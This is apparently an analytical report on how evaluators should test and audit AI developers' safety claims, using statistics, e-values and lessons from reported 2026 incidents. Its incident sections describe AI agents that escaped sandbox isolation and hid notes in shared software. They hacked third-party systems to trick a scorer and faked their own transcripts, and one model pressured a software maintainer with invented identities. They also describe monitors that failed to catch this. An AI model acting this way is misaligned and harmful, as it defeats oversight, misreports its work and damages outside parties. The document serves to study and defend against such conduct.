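Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring caught 40% of simulated attacks, when the true figure is 35%. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error is about 3.0 points and the auditor flags the 5-point overstatement, but with 100 cases the margin is about 9.6 points and the auditor attributes the same overstatement to chance. A developer that keeps its overstatement within the margin can pass every check, however many there are.

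A minimum sample size closes this gap. With 500 cases the margin is 4.3 points, small enough to expose a 5-point overstatement in the benchmark. Real samples are less reliable because chance can make the measured difference smaller or larger. If the developer adds 5 points to an ordinary sample result, a single check would flag the report about 90% of the time with 1,000 cases, but only 63% with 500. Under the secret schedule described above, a 63% detection rate would raise the chance of escaping detection after four false reports from 14% to 36%. An evaluator should therefore set the minimum based on the smallest overstatement that would matter and how often a check needs to catch it.

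A developer can have a legitimate reason for a small sample. If it tests a rare and expensive kind of attack, it may only ever have 100 cases, and a fixed minimum sample size would flag it every time. Burnat and Davidson suggest that future policies track changes in sample size. A fall from 1,000 cases to 100 in the same quarter that results got worse is a reason to doubt the developer's candour. If the sample has always been small, the evaluator has learned little about the safeguard, but has no new reason to distrust the developer.

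### Checking more often after a suspicious gap

Under the escalation policy, the auditor starts with checks in two rounds and adds more only if it sees a gap of over 4 points. Against the developer that always overstates, this policy left 4 rounds unchecked, compared with 8 when the auditor checked every third round, but it took longer to flag the first report and needed twice as many checks. Escalation also does nothing if the developer knows the dates of the initial checks, because the developer can report honestly on those dates and never trigger the rest.

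The trigger needs to take sample size into account. At a true rate of 40%, an honest report will be more than 4 points off about 1% of the time if it is based on 1,000 cases, but about 36% of the time if it is based on 100. Extra checks are a mild response to a suspicious gap, but an evaluator could still waste a lot of time on honest developers.

Escalation never led the auditor to flag a report from the company that shrinks its sample. The auditor noticed the 5-point gap and went on to check eight rounds, finding the same gap in the same direction nearly every time. But it judged each round separately, and no single gap exceeded the margin for 100 cases. If it had pooled the checks, the gap would have exceeded the margin, which at a reported rate of 40% is 4.8 points for four checks combined and 3.4 for eight.

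Pooling is therefore a good idea, but retesting the accumulated data after every check causes false alarms.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A single preplanned test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. Four independent tests of an honest developer have a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of producing at least one false alarm, and twelve have a 46% chance. When Burnat and Davidson simulated honest companies whose figures varied only through sampling error, policies with four checks raised a false alarm in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs.

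The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With four checks, each gets 1.25%, and the margin for 1,000 cases widens from 3.0 to 3.9 points. In the simulation, this kept the overall false alarm rate at or below 6.5%, but with checks every third round, the auditor took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch the company that reports the best of five metrics. The evaluator also has to know the number of checks in advance, which is difficult when a product may stay in use for years.

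Testing after every new case makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a developer claims that a safeguard fails in at most 1% of trials. An ordinary 5% test raises an alarm if, at a 1% failure rate, the chance of seeing at least as many failures is 5% or less. One failure in the first 5 trials is enough, as are two in the first 35 or three in the first 82. If the true rate is exactly 1%, an evaluator who tests after every trial has an 8% chance of a false alarm by the 35th trial and an 11% chance by the 82nd. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an evaluator who keeps testing this way indefinitely is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

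*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that checking results repeatedly and stopping as soon as a Bayesian probability passes a threshold such as 97.5% can produce far more false alarms than intended. An evaluator who wants to promise a particular false alarm rate needs a method designed for repeated checks, even if they calculate confidence with Bayes' rule.

### Adding up evidence with e-values

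An e-value measures evidence against a claim. It can't be negative, and if the claim is true, its average is at most 1. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the claim in a game that is fair if the claim is true.

Suppose the evaluator starts with $1 and keeps betting against the developer's claim, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In that case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, the evaluator could stop at $20 and profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the evaluator checks the results and whatever their reason for stopping. Raising an alarm at $20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate to at most 5%, and waiting for $100 keeps it to at most 1%.

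To use this for the safeguard, the evaluator needs a specific alternative to the claimed failure rate of at most 1%, such as 3%. A failure is three times as likely at a 3% rate as at 1%, so each failure multiplies the evidence by 3. Each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The alarm sounds when the running product reaches 20. Three failures trigger it if they occur within the first 17 trials, because 27 × 0.98¹⁴ is just over 20. Four trigger it within the first 72 trials, and five within the first 127.

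This is a likelihood ratio, as in Bayes' rule, arranged so that higher numbers count against the claim. An evaluator who began 80% confident in the 1% rate, with 3% as the only alternative, would be at most 17% confident when the alarm sounded. The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on that starting confidence, so people who disagree about the developer can still agree on the rule for raising an alarm. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the method is equivalent to the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test without the lower limit at which his test accepts the claim.

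Reducing false alarms makes real problems slower to detect. If the true failure rate is 3%, the alarm takes between 230 and 310 trials on average. At 2%, it takes between 1,500 and 2,100. Below about 1.8%, successes shrink the evidence faster than failures increase it, so the alarm may never sound, even though the claim of 1% is false. An evaluator who cares about a rate of 1.5% should therefore choose an alternative closer to the claim, which will require many more trials. Polson and colleagues warn that a badly designed method of this kind can be valid yet have no power to detect anything.

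A long good record can also delay the alarm. After 100 trials without a failure, the evidence has fallen to about 0.13. If an update then breaks the safeguard, the evaluator will need to see five failures in a row, not just three, before raising the alarm. Restarting from $1 after each update would solve this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues instead divide the original stake among all the points at which a problem might have begun. Each bet is smaller, but if the system has no problem, the total still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

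An alarm of this kind is evidence about the safeguard, and about the developer's candour only if the developer knew of the failures and didn't report them, or reported a lower rate than its own records show.

### Choosing test cases during the audit

Evaluators often decide what to test next based on what has just gone wrong. For example, an evaluator who gets one strange answer about chemistry will probably ask more chemistry questions. Ordinary statistical methods assume that the evaluator chose the cases in advance, but e-values allow for choosing them along the way, as long as the evaluator places each bet before seeing the result.

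Zhou and colleagues used this to test whether an AI system falls below a required standard on any group of questions that makes up at least 5% of its use. Their first experiment used difficult science questions and simulated systems that did worse on chemistry. Their automated auditor used each result to choose the next questions, and it found the weakness considerably more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan. An auditor told in advance where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 questions.

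The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have passed it. But its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, even though it didn't know what the categories were.

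The audits with fixed plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness. Zhou and colleagues point out that these results were statistically correct, because the auditor's own plan had failed to find a problem. The results justify concluding that a system is sound only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists, but people could easily take them as proof regardless.

An evaluator can raise an alarm at any time but can't pass a system before the audit's planned trials are complete. Zhou and colleagues treat passing an audit as rejecting the hypothesis that the auditor will find a weakness within a set number of trials. They prove that, until those trials are complete, a valid test's chance of correctly passing a system is no higher than its permitted chance of wrongly passing one. If a developer asks for a pass halfway through because nothing has gone wrong so far,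 the evaluator should refuse.

### Combining evidence from several sources

An evaluator may monitor several kinds of attack or groups of users at once and want to know whether there is a problem in any of them. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares four ways of combining the evidence from these sources. The Bonferroni method uses only the strongest evidence from any one source and raises the threshold in proportion to the number of sources. The other three use the average, the product, or an equal mixture of the two.

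The best choice depends on how widespread the problem is. In the table, there are ten sources and the alarm sounds at 20. The problem is concentrated in one source in the first case and spread thinly across all ten in the second.

| Evidence from the ten sources | Strongest source (needs 200) | Average | Product | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 500, nine at 0.5 | 500 (alarm) | 50 (alarm) | 1 | 26 (alarm) |
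| All ten at 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,024 (alarm) | 513 (alarm) |

Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulations with 250 sources. When only a few sources had a problem, the Bonferroni and average methods raised an alarm fastest, while the product method had raised none after 1,000 steps. When 30% of the sources had a problem, all four methods took about equally long. When 75% did, the product method was fastest, usually raising an alarm within 50 steps. The balanced method was close to the best in each case.

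Bharti and colleagues also tested a medical AI system on ten groups of images. Its predictions were noticeably biased in eight groups, and the product and balanced methods detected this first. After the predictions were corrected for every group except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average methods were fastest, and the balanced method was nearly as fast.

Evaluators should probably use the average unless they have good evidence that the sources are independent. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an average of e-values remains valid even when they depend on each other. The balanced method is appealing because nobody knows in advance how widespread a problem will be, but half of it is a product, which, like a product of likelihood ratios, is valid only for independent evidence. A single fault in shared software could produce weak evidence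 in all ten sources, and multiplying it would give a very large result.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, and only if the trials fit the assumptions behind the calculation. It doesn't limit the chance of missing a real problem. If the developer's monitoring records only half of the failures, a true failure rate of 3% will look like 1.5%. With the bets described above, the alarm may then never sound.

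As with an incident-free period, the trials also have to resemble real use. If a developer supplies 1,000 easy attacks, or the model recognises the trials as tests, each trial the model passes reduces the evidence against the claim but gives evaluators very little information about how the model would handle skilled attackers. Evaluators can't correct for this by choosing a different threshold.

Linked trials can cause false alarms. Suppose one customer's faulty setup makes the safeguard fail, and the software automatically retries twice. The log then contains three failures in a row, which multiply the evidence by 27 and set off the alarm, although there was only one fault. The evaluator should count the first attempt and its retries as a single trial.

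A safeguard may also fail more often because customers have started to use the model for harder tasks, and an alarm doesn't show whether the harder tasks or a fault in the safeguard caused the failures. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes newer methods that respond only to changes that worsen performance, so harmless changes don't trigger an expensive investigation. According to the paper, nobody had yet applied such tests to judging the evidence used in governance.

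Finally, counting failures works only when failures are fairly common. If the developer claims a rate of 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is three times that, the alarm will take between 23,000 and 32,000 trials on average to go off. When even one failure would be catastrophic, the evaluator can't wait for failures to accumulate, so they need to monitor warning signs that occur more often, such as one safeguard stopping an attempt to get round another.

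## Reopening earlier claims after an incident

An incident can prove an earlier safety claim false, and it often weakens other claims that had seemed unrelated. The evaluator should check the dated register of claims for any that the incident contradicts, then work out which assumption failed. Every other claim that relied on that assumption should be reopened, and the rest can stand.

### The assumption that failed at OpenAI

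In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it relied on isolation to prevent harm. The isolation should have kept the AI agents from reaching the internet or one another, but they did both through a piece of shared software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated".

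OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that the isolation had failed weeks earlier. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the shared software, and by 26 May they had used it to get online. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were communicating in the same way, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)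 reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

These dates affect which claims the evaluator reopens. The incident contradicts any claim that OpenAI's isolation was working after 26 May, and an evaluator who dated the failure from July would miss about six weeks of it. Test scores from those weeks may also overstate the agents' ability, because agents that could get online or exchange notes may have cheated. OpenAI says it trained the agents behind the July message board during this period, so the evaluator should also reopen claims about what their training rewarded.

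The incident is not evidence for or against OpenAI's claims about the safeguards on its public products, because those safeguards were off. Claims about its Astra model are harder to classify. On 28 July, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report is consistent with that, but it adds that on 19 July agents using a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. That model was from the same family as Astra but had different later training. An evaluator reviewing Astra should ask what training the two models shared.

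### Who knew what, and when

The table gives the dates for the 2026 incidents, mostly from the organisations' own reports. A dash marks a date that remains unconfirmed.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Affected parties told | Public learned | First disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
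| OpenAI's agents at the Australian Medicare portal | — | — | — | — | — |
| Three Claude models in misconfigured evaluations | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in a misconfigured evaluation | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a UK AISI test | July | — | — | By 26 August | UK AISI |
| Google's May test | May | — | — | — | — |

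The evaluator should fill an open cell only when an incident report or an affected organisation supplies a date. Even a confirmed date may need a note. For example, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, but it had known about similar behaviour since May. Its first account also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did receive an alert on 19 July, but it concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. The alert came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

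### What METR added to OpenAI's account

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of METR and Redwood researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including why the agents attacked, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

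OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts under a simpler rule that included any agent that had used the main message board during the incident. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Tracing a random sample is a good way to test whether a developer has left something out, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

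About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway.

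METR's account of the motive differs from OpenAI's first one. In July, OpenAI said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents expected the scorer to reject those answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A company that accepted the July explanation might only guard its answer keys more closely. If METR is right, impossible tasks could cause the same trouble again, however well the company protects the answers.

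METR also found that the agents had learned to fake parts of their own transcripts, with faked results in at least 96 of them, about 7%. All of these were small and obvious experiments, but METR couldn't rule out subtler fakes. Faked transcripts affect even claims that seem unrelated to the attack. For example, a developer that says its models never attempted subversion during internal use is assuming that the transcripts record what the models did. The evaluator should now check such a claim against a second record that the model can't reach, such as network logs stored elsewhere.

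The investigation had serious limits. METR couldn't question the research model that drove the attack. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of METR's analysis, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced its drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

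The agreed scope excluded security, OpenAI's response and the planned fixes, and METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. The public must therefore rely on OpenAI's account of most of the missed warnings. That account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked that it is complete. METR had earlier proposed a much broader kind of investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

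### How Anthropic's three incidents became four

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, among 141,006 evaluation runs. In each incident, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the evaluations, had left a connection open, and Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

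Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents to search the records quickly, and that they overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the July statement that the earliest incidents dated from April was also wrong.

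Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

Anthropic's finding of three incidents in the 141,006 runs it reviewed is still accurate, but its evaluations had caused more than three. A developer that reports a completed search should therefore explain how it chose the records, what it searched for, and how serious an event had to be to count. The September wording does this fairly well. It allows for milder incidents, and a reader can infer that the search would miss any harm that left no sign of internet access.

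The developer should also say how often its search misses a real case. Finding all four known incidents again is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because a search that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. The evaluator could test the search better by planting 30 realistic fake incidents. If the search found them all, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of similar cases. The evaluator should plant them in the full archive before the developer selects which transcripts to search, because the July search failed at the selection step.

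Evaluators need to search their own records too, and word the result just as carefully. METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had so far produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update. Readers can tell from this wording that the search was preliminary and that the answer might change.

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations that Irregular had built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures, and says the publication had previously reported breaches at three labs involving one vendor. An evaluator should count the open connection as one shared fault and ask every developer that used Irregular to check its own claims about isolation. The evaluator should assess what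 the models did once they were online separately, because the shared connection doesn't explain why one model stopped and another carried on.

In March, before anyone knew about the January incident, METR concluded that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The incident doesn't contradict that conclusion, because it involved an early version of the model that was pursuing its assigned task, not a goal of its own. But any part of the argument for it that depended on the absence of known incidents now deserves less weight.

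### Revising the explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, mainly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this explanation. It had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

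Another reassuring point from July became weaker. Anthropic had noted that its most recent model stopped on its own after identifying the target as real. In most of the reruns, the same model continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

The claim that product safeguards would have prevented the incidents held up better. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three incidents the company had studied in depth. But new monitors that review a model's chain of thought after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as not real. The evaluator should therefore keep the claim about the filters and reopen any claim that relies on that kind of monitoring.

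Even the September account now needs qualification. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes findings that UK AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October about an AISI test in July. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. When AISI investigated, the model often continued even after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. An evaluator can therefore no longer assume that clear evidence of a real target will make Mythos 5 stop, although this was a different incident and doesn't refute the September result.

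The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also raised its broader misalignment rating in a risk report because of the incidents, while maintaining that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. This seems reasonable, because the incidents showed that Anthropic's testing before release had failed to reveal how recklessly a model might act, but didn't show a model secretly pursuing its own goals.

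METR's own investigation of the Anthropic incidents could change the assessment again. The agreement for that investigation, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, ran for an initial eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by the start of December. METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic is a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

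Developers should date each correction and leave the original statement visible. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that changing an account is a failure of public reporting only if it is done silently. OpenAI added dated updates to the top of its July post and left the original text below. The updates would help readers more if each one also identified the sentence it corrected, since the original explanation of the motive is still unmarked.

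### Reading incident counts

Reported incidents may rise because models are becoming more dangerous, or because developers are detecting and disclosing a larger share of incidents. The number reported is the number that occurred, multiplied by the share the developer detected and the share of those it disclosed. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 40 and detects 10%. If both disclose every incident they detect, the first reports eight and the second reports four, although the second had four times as many.

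Dates help to separate the two explanations. The first of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company found all four in July and August, after it started looking. The sudden increase therefore came from better detection. Earlier detection was poor, since the January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, so it may well report more incidents even if its models improve. To compare the two periods fairly, an evaluator should run the same search on old and new records.

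The evaluator also needs to calculate the incident rate using only cyber evaluations in which the model could get online. By July, Anthropic had found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. By September, it had found seven among 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from settings where this kind of incident was far less likely, not because the models had become thousands of times safer.

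Tests that put different models in the same situation avoid the problem of detection. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Siren, a later test, left useful files and login details outside the area where a model was supposed to work. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and newer models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

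The newer models may simply have been better at recognising a test. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that they mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models, and that the researchers couldn't tell whether suspicion or training had made them more careful. But stated suspicion can't explain the whole improvement. If a model misused the material in 1.6% of all scenarios, and every case fell within the 33% where it didn't mention a test, its misuse rate in that 33% would be 4.8%, still well below 12.7%. However, a model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

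To judge candour, the evaluator should ask whether the developer could have kept the incident secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found traces that led to OpenAI, so even a developer that discloses selectively would probably have admitted its role. If a candid developer would disclose in that position with probability 0.95 and a selective one with probability 0.85, an evaluator who was 70% confident in OpenAI's candour should raise that confidence only to 72%. OpenAI's later disclosure of the warnings it had missed is better evidence of candour, because outsiders would have struggled to discover them.

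Anthropic's July disclosure is still stronger evidence of candor, because the two victims it had contacted by then hadn't noticed the intrusions. If a candid developer would have disclosed them with probability 0.9 and a selective one with probability 0.3, an evaluator's confidence that Anthropic is candid should rise from 70% to about 88%. Anthropic deserves less credit for disclosing the fourth incident, because it found that one while preparing to show the transcripts to METR and could have expected METR to find it anyway.

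## Reaching and reporting a verdict at each stage

Whether a developer should release a model depends on both the evaluator's confidence in the safety claim and how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose releasing a model based on a false claim would do 50 times as much harm as withholding a safe one. If the probability that the claim is false is p, releasing the model has an expected harm of 50p and withholding it has an expected harm of 1 − p. Release is better only if 50p is less than 1 − p, so p must be below 1/51, or about 2%.

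A confidence of 95% is therefore not enough. The evaluator in the three-stage example finished with a doubt of 5.3%. One more independent pass with a likelihood ratio of 3 would lower that to about 1.8%, just under the threshold. Passing the same test again instead would lower it only to about 4.2%, assuming the 20% chance of a software fault from the earlier example.

The evaluator can also work out whether another test is worth the delay. If withholding a safe model counts as a loss of 1, then withholding the model now, with a doubt of 5.3%, has an expected loss of 0.95. The evaluator could instead run a test that a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, and recommend release only after a pass. This lowers the expected loss to about 0.88, so the test is worth running only if the delay adds a loss of less than about 0.07. If an unsafe model would pass only 10%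 of the time, the expected loss falls to about 0.36, a reduction roughly nine times as large, which can justify a much longer delay.

Partial release is often possible too. If releasing the model only to vetted customers would provide half the benefit and cause a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to about 9%, so an evaluator whose doubt is 5.3% could recommend that limited release. Publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, calls for more caution than an ordinary release, because nobody can recall them if a later stage shows that the claim was false.

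### Who decides what a mistake costs

The figure of 50 is invented, and there is no agreed way to choose a real one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that safety-critical industries judge whether a risk is acceptable by how severe and how likely the harm is. AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Many also consider marginal risk, the difference between the risk from their model and some baseline, but they choose different baselines. A developer that compares its model with a rival's equally dangerous product may find almost no added risk. If every developer does this, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

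In practice, the developer usually sets the ratio. It earns the revenue from a release, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has an incentive to set the ratio too low. But withholding a safe model can also hurt the public, for example by delaying medical research, and an evaluator who chose a very high ratio would be no more accountable than the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for consultation because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable. Compliance reviews, such as those discussed in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, don't resolve this, because a company can fully comply with its own framework even when the threshold in it is too lenient.

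Evaluators who report odds do not have to decide how much worse it is to release a model on a false safety claim than to withhold a safe model. If the odds that the claim is true are 18 to 1, release makes sense to anyone who thinks the first mistake would do less than 18 times as much harm as the second. A regulator who puts the ratio at 1,000 would want four more independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Readers can then disagree about the harms without disputing the evaluator's reading of the evidence.

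### Telling error from deception

The verdict on the developer needs different evidence. Financial auditors have long had to judge false statements by companies, and many follow rules published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its fraud standard, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (ISA 240, revised July 2025), separates fraud from error by whether the underlying act was intentional. Evaluators can't observe a developer's intention, so they have to infer it from other signs.

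| Sign | Suggests error | Suggests deception |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | An isolated mistake | Similar mistakes in several reports |
| Direction | Some mistakes make the model look worse | Nearly all make it look safer |
| Knowledge | The writer hadn't seen the correct figure | The writer had seen it |
| Correction | Prompt and open, and it deals with the cause | Late or silent, and limited to what the evaluator found |
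| Benefit | Nothing depended on the figure | The figure only just cleared a threshold for release |

The direction of a developer's errors can be strong evidence of deception, but it is easy to overrate. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is deceptive, then finds eight wrong figures, seven of which make the model look safer. If honest mistakes are equally likely to make the model look safer or less safe, and 90% of a deceptive developer's mistakes make it look safer, the probability of deception rises to 84%. But honest staff often recheck disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones. If 70% of honest mistakes make the model look safer for this reason, the probability rises only to 45%.

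For accounting estimates, the IAASB requires auditors to compare management's earlier judgements with what happened. It also treats an unexplained change of method as a possible sign of bias. An AI evaluator can likewise compare a developer's earlier forecasts of a model's abilities with the results, and check for bias if a scoring rule changed without explanation shortly before a release.

The signs of whether a developer meant to deceive often conflict. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer made its model look safer, but the company gave METR the information that exposed the mistake, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had wanted to hide the error. OpenAI's July description of its test environment as "highly isolated" would be deceptive if the people who wrote it knew that colleagues had seen agents online in May, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they knew. Evaluators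 should ask who drafted a false statement and what that person had read, because one team in a large company may not know what another has found.

### Withdrawing reliance without proving intent

An evaluator can stop relying on a developer's word before knowing why it was wrong. Suppose a developer would report a pass 80% of the time when a claim is false, either because it hides bad results or because its careless testing misses most problems. If it would report a pass 95% of the time when the claim is true, the likelihood ratio of a reported pass is about 1.2, so the evaluator should give the report the same small weight whether the developer is dishonest or careless.

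Auditors follow a similar rule. Under the IAASB's standard, they must look into an allegation of fraud once it reaches them, but they don't decide whether fraud has legally occurred. ISA 580 covers written representations, the formal statements that managers sign for their auditors. Under the Australian version, published by AUASB, auditors with concerns about management must consider how far those concerns affect the reliability of its statements and of the audit evidence in general, whether the concerns are about competence, diligence or integrity.

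The developer's intent affects what the evaluator should check next. If the developer is careless, checking a random sample of its figures should show how often it is wrong. A deceptive developer is more likely to mislead where the evaluator can't easily look, so the evaluator should concentrate on the claims that the safety conclusion depends on and on records that the developer can't alter.

In the published verdict, evaluators should claim only what they can show. An evaluator who writes "Seven of the eight errors we found favoured the developer, and we no longer rely on figures we haven't checked" reports a serious finding without accusing anyone of lying. A false accusation would be unfair and would give other developers a reason not to invite reviewers.

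### How auditors reconsider earlier assurances

When auditors find a misstatement caused by fraud, they have to reconsider the reliability of management's other statements and of evidence they have already accepted. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, they also consider, where relevant, whether it affects audits of earlier years. The IAASB advises that fraud is unlikely to be isolated, because the pressure or opportunity behind it may have led to other cases. Even a small fraud can be significant if senior managers took part, because they vouch for everything else.

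Management's written representations are important evidence, but they are never enough by themselves. If one conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must try to resolve the conflict and, if that fails, reassess management itself. According to the AUASB text, the auditor must refuse to give an opinion unless management confirms in writing that it has met its responsibility for preparing the accounts, given the auditor all the relevant information, and recorded every transaction. The auditor must also refuse if doubts about management's integrity make these statements unreliable.

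METR's checklist includes a catch-all assumption that the developer has shared everything essential. If an evaluator stops believing this, they should reopen every issue in the log that they closed on the developer's word alone. Issues they settled by checking original records can usually stay closed, unless the developer could have altered the records.

The revised standard also requires auditors to reconsider, before they finish, whether their assessment of the fraud risks still holds and whether they have enough evidence. They should stay alert near the end, when deadlines are close and late evidence may cast doubt on what they accepted earlier. AI evaluators with only a few days of access are under at least as much pressure.

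### Four kinds of opinion

An auditor who is satisfied with a company's accounts gives an unmodified opinion. The IAASB's *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* (ISA 705) adds three other opinions. The auditor chooses among them based on whether they have found a material error or lack evidence, and whether the problem is pervasive, for instance because it affects a large part of the accounts. The last column suggests how an AI evaluator might use each opinion.

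| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | Possible wording for a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material error | The evidence supports the claim. |
| Qualified | There is a material error, or a gap that could hide one, but it isn't pervasive | The evidence supports the claim, except for stolen copies, which we couldn't test. |
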